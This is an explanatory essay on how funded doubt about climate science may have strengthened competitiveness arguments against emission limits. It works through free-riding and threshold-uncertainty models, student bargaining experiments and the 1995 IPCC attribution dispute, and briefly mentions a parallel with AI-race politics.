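# Manufactured doubt, disputed attribution and competitiveness arguments in climate politics, with a comparison to AI

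## What is the claim that doubt opened the way for competitiveness arguments?

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and warms the planet. Governments have negotiated over limits on these emissions since the late 1980s, and opponents of the limits have used two main arguments. The first is that humans may not be causing the warming, or that it may do little harm. The second, the competitiveness argument, is that a country that restrains an industry will lose jobs, output or power to rivals that do not. Fossil-fuel companies and their trade associations paid for campaigns that spread doubt about the science. Governments, above all the United States government, cited competitiveness when they refused limits.

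The claim is that the doubt made the refusals easier. A government might accept some loss of trade to prevent warming if it is convinced that warming is a grave danger, but it has little reason to do so if it is unsure whether there is any danger.

People now ask the same question about AI because experts disagree about how dangerous it is, the companies building it have money and influence, and politicians cite the race with China as a reason against restraint. One large difference is that the heads of leading AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown in September 2026, and the US government refused.

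### The basic chronology

In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Congress about warming, and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) dates the emergence of climate change as a major public issue to these two events. In 1989 US manufacturers founded the Global Climate Coalition (GCC), which opposed mandatory emission limits until 2001.

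Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. It contained no binding emissions cuts, at US insistence, and the US Senate approved it that October by voice vote. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set binding targets for developed countries, which were to bring their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2012, but none for developing countries, including China and India. President Clinton's administration never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush's administration withdrew from it in March 2001. The 2015 Paris Agreement covers both rich and poor countries and lets each choose its own target.

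The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump ordered the second exit on 20 January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. That same month the administration announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) reported that the exit from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027, a year after the formal notice. The legality of that exit is disputed, including whether a president can take the country out alone, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*.

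For the second year running, no official US delegation went to the annual UN climate conference, held in Turkey in November 2026 (ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026) gives the background). US governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). The absence matters because the United States is the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gas, after China, and the largest historically.

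### The four links

Set out in full, the claim is a chain of four links, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Companies fund doubt. Payments, contracts and internal memos could show this, but the money alone is not enough, since companies also pay for honest research. The documents have to show that the purpose was to prevent limits.
2. Doubt lowers the believed benefit of restraint. Here the evidence has to concern what people thought. Did voters or officials whom the campaigns reached come to expect less harm from warming than they otherwise would have? Polls and experiments can help. A complication is that people who already disliked regulation may have picked up the doubt afterwards, as a respectable reason for a view they held anyway.
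3. The cost of restraint relative to rivals then decides. Speeches about lost jobs do not establish this, because politicians give many reasons for what they do. Better evidence would be a record of officials weighing the two sides, or a comparison with a government that faced the same foreign competition, believed firmly in the danger and accepted limits.
4. Governments refuse limits. Votes and withdrawals are public, so the refusals themselves are easy to establish. What takes work is showing that they came about through the steps above and not by some other route.

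The claim holds only if every link in the chain does. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the first three links, and certain that governments refused, should be about 51% sure of the whole claim if the links are independent. Some links are less certain than others because documents show what companies paid for and what governments decided, but nobody recorded what a senator would have believed without the campaign.

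Brulle points out that the US government took no successful action to limit carbon emissions in all the years the GCC existed. That timing is consistent with the claim, but it would also be consistent with the GCC having had no effect. Brulle credits the coalition with an important part in obstructing climate policy, but also names other influences, such as other industry coalitions that opposed climate action, large corporations and conservative think tanks.

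### Free-riding and relative gains

Economists have an explanation for weak climate policy, called free-riding, that doesn't depend on doubt about climate science. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the benefit is spread across the world, so each country does best for itself by leaving the cuts to others.

In the simplest version of the model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), a country that acts alone and in its own interest sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Suppose that damage is $50 and there are ten countries of equal size. Each bears $5 of the damage from every ton, so each will make only the cuts that cost less than $5 a ton, even though a cut costing $20 would spare the world $50. The average carbon price is then 10% of the efficient one. For countries of unequal size,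 the fraction is the sum of the squares of their shares of world output. Using actual shares, Nordhaus gets about 12%.

Treaties have limited effect because the incentive to leave grows as more countries join. Each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the group further above what any member would choose alone. In Nordhaus's model, only groups of two or three countries are stable. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with a carbon price one-fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol. He proposes that countries with a common carbon price penalize those that stay out by putting a tariff on their exports to the group.

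The countries in this model all know exactly how much damage a ton of emissions does, yet they make only about an eighth of the cuts they should. So a refusal to cut emissions is not in itself a sign of doubt. But doubt can reduce cuts further. If a government comes to believe that the damage is $25 a ton rather than $50, the price it will pay on its own account falls from $5 to $2.50.

The simple model also leaves out trade, the subject of the competitiveness argument. When countries trade, a steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions can lose orders to a foreign one that does not. The country that acts first then bears the cost of lost business as well as the cost of cutting emissions, and some of the emissions it cut are produced abroad instead.

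A state that cares about relative gains will pay less to cut emissions. Relative gains are what a state wins or loses compared with its rivals, rather than in absolute terms. Suppose one of the ten countries above has a single rival of its own size and counts each dollar the rival gains as a 50-cent loss to itself. Each ton it cuts saves it $5 of damage but also saves the rival $5, which it counts as a $2.50 loss, so the most it will pay to cut a ton falls from $5 to $2.50. If it counted each dollar the rival gained as a full dollar lost, it would pay nothing. When an order moves to the rival, the country counts both its own lost business and the rival's gain as losses.

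Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how far states think like this. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued for the realist school that more optimistic theorists had misunderstood why states without a common authority are reluctant to cooperate. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that the pursuit of relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters much less when there are more than two. Nearly 200 countries take part in the climate talks, so the concern ought to be weaker there, but it applies in full if officials in Washington compare American gains only with China's.

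Some researchers also dispute that free-riding drives climate policy. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that if it did, countries would match one another's cuts and would do nothing without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They found neither pattern, and proposed that the main conflict is between those who gain and those who lose from climate policy within each country. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, disputed their reading of the theory. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*.

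Campaigns of doubt could have mattered a good deal if the domestic contest explains most refusals, because they targeted domestic politics, where the decisions were made. They had little to add if free-riding is the main explanation.

### Kinds of doubt and kinds of attribution

Manufactured doubt is public doubt that someone produces or amplifies to prevent regulation of a risk rather than to improve knowledge about it. Doubt is sincere when people hold it because the evidence seems insufficient to them, whatever political use others make of it. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. A scientist with sincere doubts may still appear in an advertisement that a coal company paid for, and one speaker can have both motives.

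Doubt lowers the benefit a government expects from restraint, whether it comes from company campaigns or from real scientific uncertainty. But the claim that companies opened the way for competitiveness arguments requires that their campaigns added to the doubt. If officials in the early 1990s would have been just as unsure after reading only the scientific journals, the campaigns did not have this effect.

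In climate science, "attribution" means establishing what caused an observed change or harm, and how much of it each cause explains. The famous dispute was over whether humans were causing the warming. Source attribution, by contrast, assigns shares of warming or damage to particular countries or companies. A government can accept that humans are heating the planet and still argue that its own share is too small to matter. That position leads easily to the futility argument, the claim that one country's restraint achieves nothing because others will continue.

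The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this kind of argument in February 2026, when it rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for regulating them. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the agency argued that it lacked the legal authority, that emissions from new US vehicles were too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them was costly and futile. None of these arguments requires disputing climate measurements.

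### Three strengths of the claim

"Doubt opened the way" can mean at least three things. Each concerns what governments would have done if companies had never paid to promote doubt but any sincere doubt had remained.

- Doubt was necessary: without it, governments would have accepted limits.
- Doubt helped: without it, they might still have refused, but refusal would have been less likely, or later, or harder to sustain.
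- Doubt was incidental: they would have refused anyway, at about the same time and on much the same terms.

Let *p* be the chance of refusal without the campaigns and *q* the chance with them. Doubt was necessary if *p* is close to zero, incidental if *p* equals *q*, and helped if *p* lies in between. A campaign that raised the chance of refusal from 85% to 90% helped, and so did one that raised it from 20% to 90%, so anyone who says doubt helped should say roughly how much. The answer can also differ from one decision to the next.

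In his 2025 order to leave the Paris Agreement, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements*, President Trump cited jobs, growth and unfair burdens, and counted lower greenhouse gas emissions among the country's successes. The order contains no argument about climate science, so doubt seems at first to be incidental to recent US policy.

The EPA's decision comes closer to an experiment. When the agency proposed it in August 2025, it argued that the science was too uncertain. It relied mainly on a report by five scientists with contrarian views, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. By February the agency had dropped that argument from its main grounds for the rule, but it reached the same result. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, describes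 a strategy of arguing from the statute instead of debating climate science.

That is probably only weak evidence that the doubt was incidental to this decision. Two weeks before the agency signed the rule, a federal court declared that the group of scientists behind the report had violated the law on open meetings and balanced membership, which gave the agency a legal motive to distance itself from the report. We also can't tell from the reasons an agency gives in 2026 how much the public would have resisted the same rule if it had not heard three decades of argument over whether the warming was real.

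## Why would uncertainty make a competitiveness argument stronger?

How much doubt helps a competitiveness argument depends on how large the loss to rivals is and how much weight the government gives it.

### A decision rule

No government decides by formula, but a simple rule shows how doubt and competitiveness combine. Suppose that a state accepts restraint if

*pB* > *c* + *rL*

Here *p* is the state's estimate of the probability that restraint will avert damage, *B* is the damage averted, *c* is the direct cost of restraint, *L* is the loss relative to rivals, and *r* is the weight the state gives to that loss. *B* counts only damage to the state itself, so the rule already accounts for free-riding.

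Suppose *B* is 100, *c* is 20, *L* is 30 and *r* is 1. Restraint then costs a total of 50, so the state accepts it if *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.8, the expected benefit is 80 and the state accepts. If a campaign of doubt lowers *p* to 0.4, the expected benefit falls to 40 and the state refuses.

If the state gives no weight to its rivals, *r* is 0 and restraint costs only 20. The break-even probability falls to 0.2, so the state accepts restraint whether *p* is 0.8 or 0.4, and the same campaign doesn't change its decision. But if *r* is 1 and the loss to rivals is 90, restraint costs 110, which is more than the damage it could avert. The state then refuses even when it is certain of the danger, so a campaign to spread doubt is unnecessary.

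In the first example, doubt and competitiveness together make a state refuse restraint, but neither is enough alone. A state with *p* = 0.8 accepts restraint despite losing 30 to its rivals, and a state with *p* = 0.4 would accept it if it had no rivals. An official explaining the refusal might well mention only the lost jobs, so speeches about jobs don't show that doubt was irrelevant.

The rule also gives the size of the loss that opponents of restraint have to show. When *p* is 0.8, they must persuade the state that it will lose more than 60 to its rivals. When *p* is 0.4, a loss of just over 20 is enough, so doubt has cut the loss they must show by two-thirds. But doubt reverses the decision only if the expected loss lies between 20 and 60, because at either value of *p* the state accepts restraint when the loss is smaller and refuses it when the loss is larger. Whether doubt mattered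 to a real decision therefore depends on how large officials thought the loss would be.

Doubt about the science lowers *p* in the rule, and so does the futility argument, even for an official who is sure that humans are warming the planet.

### Known and unknown thresholds

The rule takes the behaviour of other countries as given. In a negotiation, each country's actions depend on what it expects the others to do, and uncertainty can disrupt those expectations too. The economist Scott Barrett has worked out how this happens when there is a threshold, a level of emissions beyond which warming becomes catastrophic.

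Ordinary free-riding is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country gains by holding back, but all are worse off if they all do. In a coordination problem, each country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, showed that a known threshold for catastrophe can turn the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem, and that uncertainty about where the threshold lies will usually turn it back into a prisoners' dilemma.

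One of Barrett's examples has twenty identical countries. Each unit of emissions cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country, because it slows gradual warming. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A country acting only in its own interest cuts 1 unit, because any further unit would cost it more than it gets back. To avoid catastrophe, the twenty must cut 600 units between them, or 30 each.

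Suppose nineteen countries each cut their 30 and the last one considers cutting only 1. It would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits from slower warming, for a gain of 420.5, but it would also bring on the catastrophe. It will therefore cut its full 30 if the catastrophe would cost it more than 420.5. Catastrophe remains possible, because a country that expects the others to do nothing can't prevent it alone and has no reason to try. A treaty can solve this problem by assuring each country that the others will act. It doesn't need penalties, because the prospect of catastrophe is enough to keep each country from cutting less.

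If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 550 and 650 units, with every value equally likely, the countries would have to cut 650 units to be safe, or 32.5 each. The last unit costs a country about 32.5, returns 1 in slower warming, and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. A country acting for itself will cut that unit only if the catastrophe would cost it more than 3,150, because the 1% reduction in risk must be worth more than the remaining 31.5. (Barrett's table gives 9,923, which seems to be more than the model requires, but the argument holds with either figure.) If the twenty countries acted as one, they would eliminate the risk once the catastrophe cost each of them 78.

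If the threshold for catastrophic climate change is known, a country that cuts emissions by a little less than its share brings on the catastrophe and suffers from it too. If the threshold is unknown, the same shortfall only slightly raises the risk of catastrophe, and other countries bear most of the increase. Barrett points out that uncertainty about the threshold can give countries good reason to cut more in total, yet lead them to cut less.

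Impact uncertainty, not knowing how bad the catastrophe would be, has no such effect in the model. If countries care only about the average harm, and uncertainty doesn't change that average, they behave as though they knew the harm exactly.

Real climate thresholds are highly uncertain. Barrett cites an estimate that the critical concentration of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million.

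### Experiments with students

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the model with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for money in groups of ten. Each student could put up to twenty poker chips into a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

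When the group knew that the threshold was 150 chips, each student's fair share was fifteen chips, which cost €6. A student who kept back the five expensive ones would save €5 but cause everyone, including themselves, to lose €15. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200, an expensive chip reduced the chance of that loss by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each student. Every chip also paid each student 5 cents, so the student who bought it got back 20 cents for a euro. The ten students together got back €2, so this was a prisoners' dilemma.

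*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added 300 students and three narrower ranges. In theory, cooperation should hold if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. That figure is the €15 loss divided by 95 cents, the net cost of an expensive chip to the student who buys it. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row.

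| Threshold (chips) | Loss if missed | Average group contribution (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

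Cooperation broke down at about the level of uncertainty the theory predicts. When the threshold was somewhere between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group gave even 140. In each of the two groups that failed when the threshold and the loss were both known, one student had given far less than they pledged.

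Students facing the widest range proposed an average of 166 chips for the group, compared with 152 among those who knew the threshold. They pledged an average of about sixteen chips each but gave fewer than eight. That was still more than the zero expected from purely self-interested players, and the most common contribution was ten, the number of cheap chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no damage in the game, where the loss averaged €15 and never fell below €10, so avoiding it was always worth the money. This doesn't show that doubt about how harmful warming is would also do no damage, because fossil-fuel companies promoted the idea that there might be little or no harm to avoid.

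A game by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, which Barrett also analyses, comes closer to this kind of doubt. Six players with €40 each had to raise €120 between them or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep the other €20 if the group succeeded, while a player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4. Half of the ten groups reached the target, although the players couldn't communicate. If the players had believed that the risk was 40%, they could have expected to keep €24 by paying nothing, so it would have made no sense for the group to pay, even though everyone knew exactly where the threshold was.

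Later experiments broadly support the finding about thresholds but suggest that it depends on the circumstances. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played over ten rounds, so they could see what others had given and respond. Wide uncertainty still undermined cooperation. Halfway through, some groups learned that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 10% of the average threshold raised contributions but didn't reliably prevent the loss, and narrowing it to within 30% didn't help.

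*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a newer experiment with 750 participants, in which Hurlstone, White and Newell varied how demanding the target was. When the average threshold was half of what a group had to spend, groups gave about as much under uncertainty as when they knew the threshold. When it was three-quarters, uncertainty significantly reduced what they gave. Perhaps people tolerate uncertainty when the cost of safety is modest and use it as a reason to hold back when the cost is high. That would fit the decision rule, under which doubt can defeat a more expensive policy but not a cheap one.

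### From students to states

None of these players earned anything by finishing ahead of the others, so *r* in the decision rule was zero. The experiments therefore show that uncertainty can wreck cooperation even without that incentive. The effect might be greater on a government that fears losing ground to China, but the experiments didn't measure that.

The experiments also leave out persuasion. Barrett and Dannenberg showed the students a spinning wheel that would pick the threshold, so everyone knew the odds and agreed on them. When asked afterwards for their best guesses of the threshold and the loss, the students were right on average. Cooperation collapsed even though they understood the risk correctly. Manufactured doubt is supposed to work by giving people a mistaken idea of the risk, so these results are relevant to sincere uncertainty but give little evidence about the effect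 of a campaign.

States also differ from the students in more obvious ways. The students were anonymous, had identical resources and played one round for money, and their instructions never mentioned climate change. Countries are very unequal, deal with one another for decades and can retaliate. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out, which gave governments a reason to join that none of the students had. A student decides alone, with a few euros at stake, while a president has to consider the legislature, voters and industries that would bear the cost.

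Barrett and Dannenberg argue that their results match the record of the climate talks. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a limit of 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. This does resemble their results, but ordinary free-riding would also produce pledges that were too small, even without a threshold.

### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

A serious objection to all this is that uncertainty about a grave harm should make a government more careful, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

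Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) expressed the objection mathematically in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*. Economists generally assume that damage rises faster than temperature, so that the fourth degree of warming does more harm than the third. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, the damage is 9. If it is equally likely to be 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3, but the average damage is 13, because the extra damage at 5 degrees is greater than the damage avoided at 1 degree.

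In their simulation, Lewandowsky and colleagues kept the average warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 3°C and widened the uncertainty around it fivefold. Average damage rose from about 9.3 to 14.8, and the chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. They also concluded that if experts' average estimate of the chance of passing a dangerous temperature stays the same, wider disagreement among them makes it more likely that the true risk is very high.

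Weitzman (2009) went further, arguing in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that as outcomes become more extreme, their probability may fall so slowly that they dominate the whole calculation. Using studies that the IPCC had collected in 2007, Weitzman estimated that if governments tightened their policies only gradually, there was very roughly a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no upper limit, and almost any expense to reduce it is worthwhile. Nordhaus (2010) replied that this holds only under limited conditions, which concern the kind of uncertainty and how strongly society dislikes risk.

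These arguments are sound advice for a single planner who counts all the world's damage, but they are weaker for separate countries. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, suppose wider uncertainty raises the expected worldwide damage from $50 a ton to $80. A planner would raise the carbon price by $30, while a country acting for itself would raise its price by only $3, from $5 to $8. The country becomes more cautious, but the gap between its price and the planner's grows from $45 to $72.

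Weitzman's argument would also apply to countries acting separately if all his assumptions held. Barrett accepts that if the expected loss is unlimited, even a tenth of it is unlimited, and every country should put its economy on a war footing whatever the others do. But this assumes that a catastrophe can reduce a society's welfare without limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that the same assumption, applied to individuals, gives each life an infinite value, which people's everyday choices contradict. Once Barrett drops the assumption, the prospect of an extreme outcome makes little difference to what countries do on their own.

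The argument for caution and the campaigns of doubt also involve different changes in belief. Lewandowsky and colleagues widened the range of possible outcomes and held the average fixed, whereas doubt that lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.4 halves the average. The case for restraint would survive such doubt only if people also became more worried about the worst outcomes. In the decision rule, a state whose *p* had fallen to 0.4 would still accept restraint at a cost of 50 if it had also come to believe that the damage might be 250 instead of 100, since the expected benefit would then be 100. But Lewandowsky and colleagues observe that political appeals to uncertainty tend to emphasize the chance that the problem is less serious than scientists expect.

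## What was disputed about the causes of warming, and what is settled now?

In 1990 a well-informed scientist could reasonably suspect that most of the warming up to then was natural. The evidence now rules that out, and the remaining arguments are mostly about how much harm the warming does and whose emissions matter. Knowing what scientists could show at the time helps in judging whether a particular doubt was sincere.

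### How scientists identify a cause

Climate scientists distinguish detection from attribution. To detect a change, they must show that it is larger than natural variability would explain. To attribute it, they must also rule out other plausible causes, as Physics Today explained in August 1996. A rise in average temperature does not by itself establish the cause, because the sun, volcanoes and slow exchanges of heat between ocean and air also affect the average.

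Researchers therefore look for a "fingerprint", a pattern that one cause would produce and others would not. Edwards and Schneider (1997) give examples in *The 1995 IPCC Report*. A brighter sun would warm both the lower atmosphere (the troposphere) and the stratosphere above it. Greenhouse gases warm the troposphere but cool the stratosphere. Sulfate particles from burning coal and oil cool the troposphere, mainly by day and mainly in the Northern Hemisphere.

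The standard method compares these patterns with observations in a regression:

*y* = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + noise

Here *y* is the observed pattern of change. Each *x* is the pattern a climate model produces from one cause alone, and each *b* is the factor that scales that pattern to match the observations.

Suppose that, according to the model, human emissions should have warmed the troposphere by 1 degree and cooled the stratosphere by 1 degree, while a change in the sun should have warmed both by 0.2. Suppose also that the troposphere actually warmed by 0.9 degrees and the stratosphere cooled by 0.7. The only way to match both measurements is to multiply the modelled effects of human emissions by 0.8 and those of the sun by 0.5. Human emissions then explain 0.8 of the 0.9 degrees of warming in the troposphere, and the sun explains 0.1.

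Real studies use many more measurements, so no set of coefficients fits exactly. Researchers therefore estimate how far chance could have shifted each coefficient, using long model runs in which nothing outside the climate system changes. They attribute a change to a cause if the confidence interval for its coefficient excludes zero and includes one, according to *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023). A coefficient of zero means the pattern is absent, and a coefficient of one means the effect is as large as the model predicts. An interval of 0.5 to 1.1 for human emissions would meet both conditions. An interval of 0.3 to 0.7 would show a human influence, but a smaller one than the model predicted.

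A single heatwave needs a different calculation, because heatwaves also happened before humans changed the climate. Researchers estimate the chance of such an event in today's climate, *P*₁, and in a simulated climate without human emissions, *P*₀. The fraction of attributable risk is

1 − *P*₀/*P*₁

If a heatwave has a 1% chance each year without human-caused warming and a 4% chance with it, the fraction of the risk attributable to that warming is 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 0.75. One in four such heatwaves in today's climate would have happened anyway, but the calculation can't show which ones.

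### The IPCC's findings since 1990

The table paraphrases what the IPCC concluded about the human role in each of its six main assessments.

| Year | Finding | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be largely natural, and unequivocal detection is unlikely for a decade or more | None |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66% to 90% |
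| 2007 | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the dominant cause of that warming | Over 95% |
| 2021 | Human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Stated as fact |

The IPCC changed what it claimed about human influence, as well as how confident it was. In 1995 it said only that some human influence was visible. From 2001 it said that humans had probably caused more than half of the recent warming. Its best estimate in 2021 was that humans had caused essentially all of the warming since the late 19th century.

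*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 and is increasing by about 0.27°C a decade. Averaged over 2016 to 2025, observed warming was 1.26°C, and the best estimate of the human contribution was 1.24°C, with a range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C.

### The dispute over Chapter 8

The 1995 finding led to a public fight. Chapter 8 of the IPCC's Second Assessment Report covered detection and attribution, and its lead author was Ben Santer of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Models that included only carbon dioxide implied that the planet should have warmed by about 1°C over the previous century, twice the measured warming. Critics such as Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia had correctly pointed out this mismatch. When researchers added sulfate particles to the models, the predicted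 pattern came much closer to the observed one, and the match improved over time.

Delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid in November 1995 to review the report. Saudi Arabia led the opposition to the chapter. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who was there, recalled that Saudi delegates often objected soon after receiving notes from the representative of the Global Climate Coalition (GCC). Kenya's delegate proposed dropping the chapter, then spent hours with its authors and told the meeting that it should stay. The governments approved a summary stating that the evidence, on balance, pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate". Caveats made up three-quarters of the paragraph containing that sentence.

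Santer revised the chapter after the meeting. In *The IPCC* (1996), the Global Climate Coalition accused the IPCC of "cleansing" it of doubt for political reasons. The revision had removed a concluding summary, including a statement that "no study to date has positively attributed all or part" of the observed change to humans. It had also removed the draft's answer, "We do not know", to the question of when scientists would identify a human effect. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charges in the *Wall Street Journal* in June, in *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996). Seitz had not been in Madrid or contacted Santer.

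Santer and 40 other scientists replied that reviewers and governments had asked for the changes, and that IPCC procedures required authors to respond. They wrote that the draft from before the Madrid meeting had reached the same conclusion, and that about a fifth of the published chapter was still about uncertainties. The US government had itself asked that the authors modify their text after the discussion in Madrid. The newspaper left out the names of the 40 co-signatories and printed less than half of a supporting letter from Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, and two colleagues. Both letters appear in full in the American Meteorological Society and UCAR's *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996).

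The evidence doesn't support the charge of fraud, but the complaint about procedure had some merit. Edwards and Schneider found that the IPCC's rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after its acceptance, and they recommended clearer ones. Schneider was not neutral, since he had signed Santer's letter. The journal *Nature* judged the GCC's analysis generally false, but thought the edits might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions. The GCC also said that the full IPCC had accepted the old version of the chapter at its December 1995 session, while Santer said the revised version was ready before the session began.

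A GCC spokesman told Physics Today that the coalition did not oppose the report's conclusions, only changes that made a human influence "appear to be more certain than it is". The coalition also objected to a new passage that distinguished "practically meaningful" attribution from "statistically unambiguous" attribution, because it implied that governments need not wait for rigorous proof. That objection is about the evidentiary standard, or how strong the proof of a risk must be before a government acts on it. Schneider thought there was an 80% to 90% chance that natural variability had not caused the warming. Scientists usually want at least 95% before they announce a finding, but a government that waits for 95% has to consider the damage the delay will do if the scientists turn out to be right.

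Bolin answered the critics in July 1996 at the UN climate conference in Geneva. According to the IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2* (1996), he said that governments had agreed on the disputed paragraph after extensive discussion, and that the IPCC had already considered many of the objections and found their scientific basis inadequate. Ministers at the conference drew up a declaration to "recognize and endorse" the report (UNFCCC, 1996). But the conference as a whole only noted the declaration and did not resolve how to treat the report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996).

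The United States changed its position at the same conference. It had officially cited scientific uncertainty as its reason for refusing binding targets, but Under-Secretary of State Tim Wirth now announced support for a "realistic but binding target" and quoted the IPCC report at length. The policy changed soon after doubt about attribution shrank, which is some evidence that this doubt had been delaying limits. But officials can also cite science for a decision they made for other reasons, and Edwards and Schneider concede that nobody can know exactly how much the report influenced this one.

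### Which doubts were reasonable?

In 1990 it was reasonable to doubt that humans had caused any of the observed warming, as the IPCC acknowledged. But there was already no reasonable doubt that adding carbon dioxide to the air would eventually warm the planet. The IPCC was certain of this because it follows from how the gas absorbs heat.

By 1995 some human influence was more likely than not, but nobody had measured its size. Researchers knew little about how much temperatures vary naturally over a century, and they were unsure how strongly sulfates cool the planet. The GCC could quote real doubts that Santer and his co-authors had written into the draft. Some critics went further and asserted that the warming was natural. Edwards and Schneider call that scientifically meaningless, because the critics gave no estimate of how likely a natural cause was.

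In 2001 the IPCC's odds still allowed up to a one-in-three chance that greenhouse gases had not caused most of the recent warming. By 2013 the chance that humans were not the main cause was below one in twenty. Natural variability was still the weakest point, because thermometer records are short and researchers depend on models for the rest. Sippel and colleagues (2021) noted that in a few models with unusually large natural swings, the observed trend was only about twice the standard deviation. If those models were right, natural variability remained a highly unlikely but not completely implausible explanation for a substantial part of the warming.

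It's still reasonable to be unsure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will eventually cause, how much warming particles from air pollution have offset, or how rainfall will change in a particular region. These uncertainties affect how much a government should spend on cutting emissions, but they aren't reasons to doubt that humans are causing the warming.

### Criticism of the regression method

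The economist Ross McKitrick has argued since 2021 that the fingerprinting regression is statistically unsound. He mainly criticized a 1999 paper by Myles Allen and Simon Tett, whose method the IPCC adopted in its 2001 report. He objected that Allen and Tett had omitted a condition for unbiased results, that the noise must be unrelated to the patterns in the regression. If a natural cycle had warmed the planet over the same decades as greenhouse gases, and researchers left it out, the regression might attribute its warming to the gases. McKitrick also argued that a wrong regression could still pass the usual check, which compares the regression's leftover errors with the natural variability in climate models.

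Statisticians who reviewed the method in response concluded that it would remain valid despite much of this criticism if the model run used to estimate natural variability is independent of the observations and the estimate is accurate. If the estimate is poor, the coefficients should still be right on average, but less precise. An omitted cause would remain a problem, but it could be mistaken for greenhouse gases only if it warmed the troposphere while cooling the stratosphere, which a brighter sun would not do.

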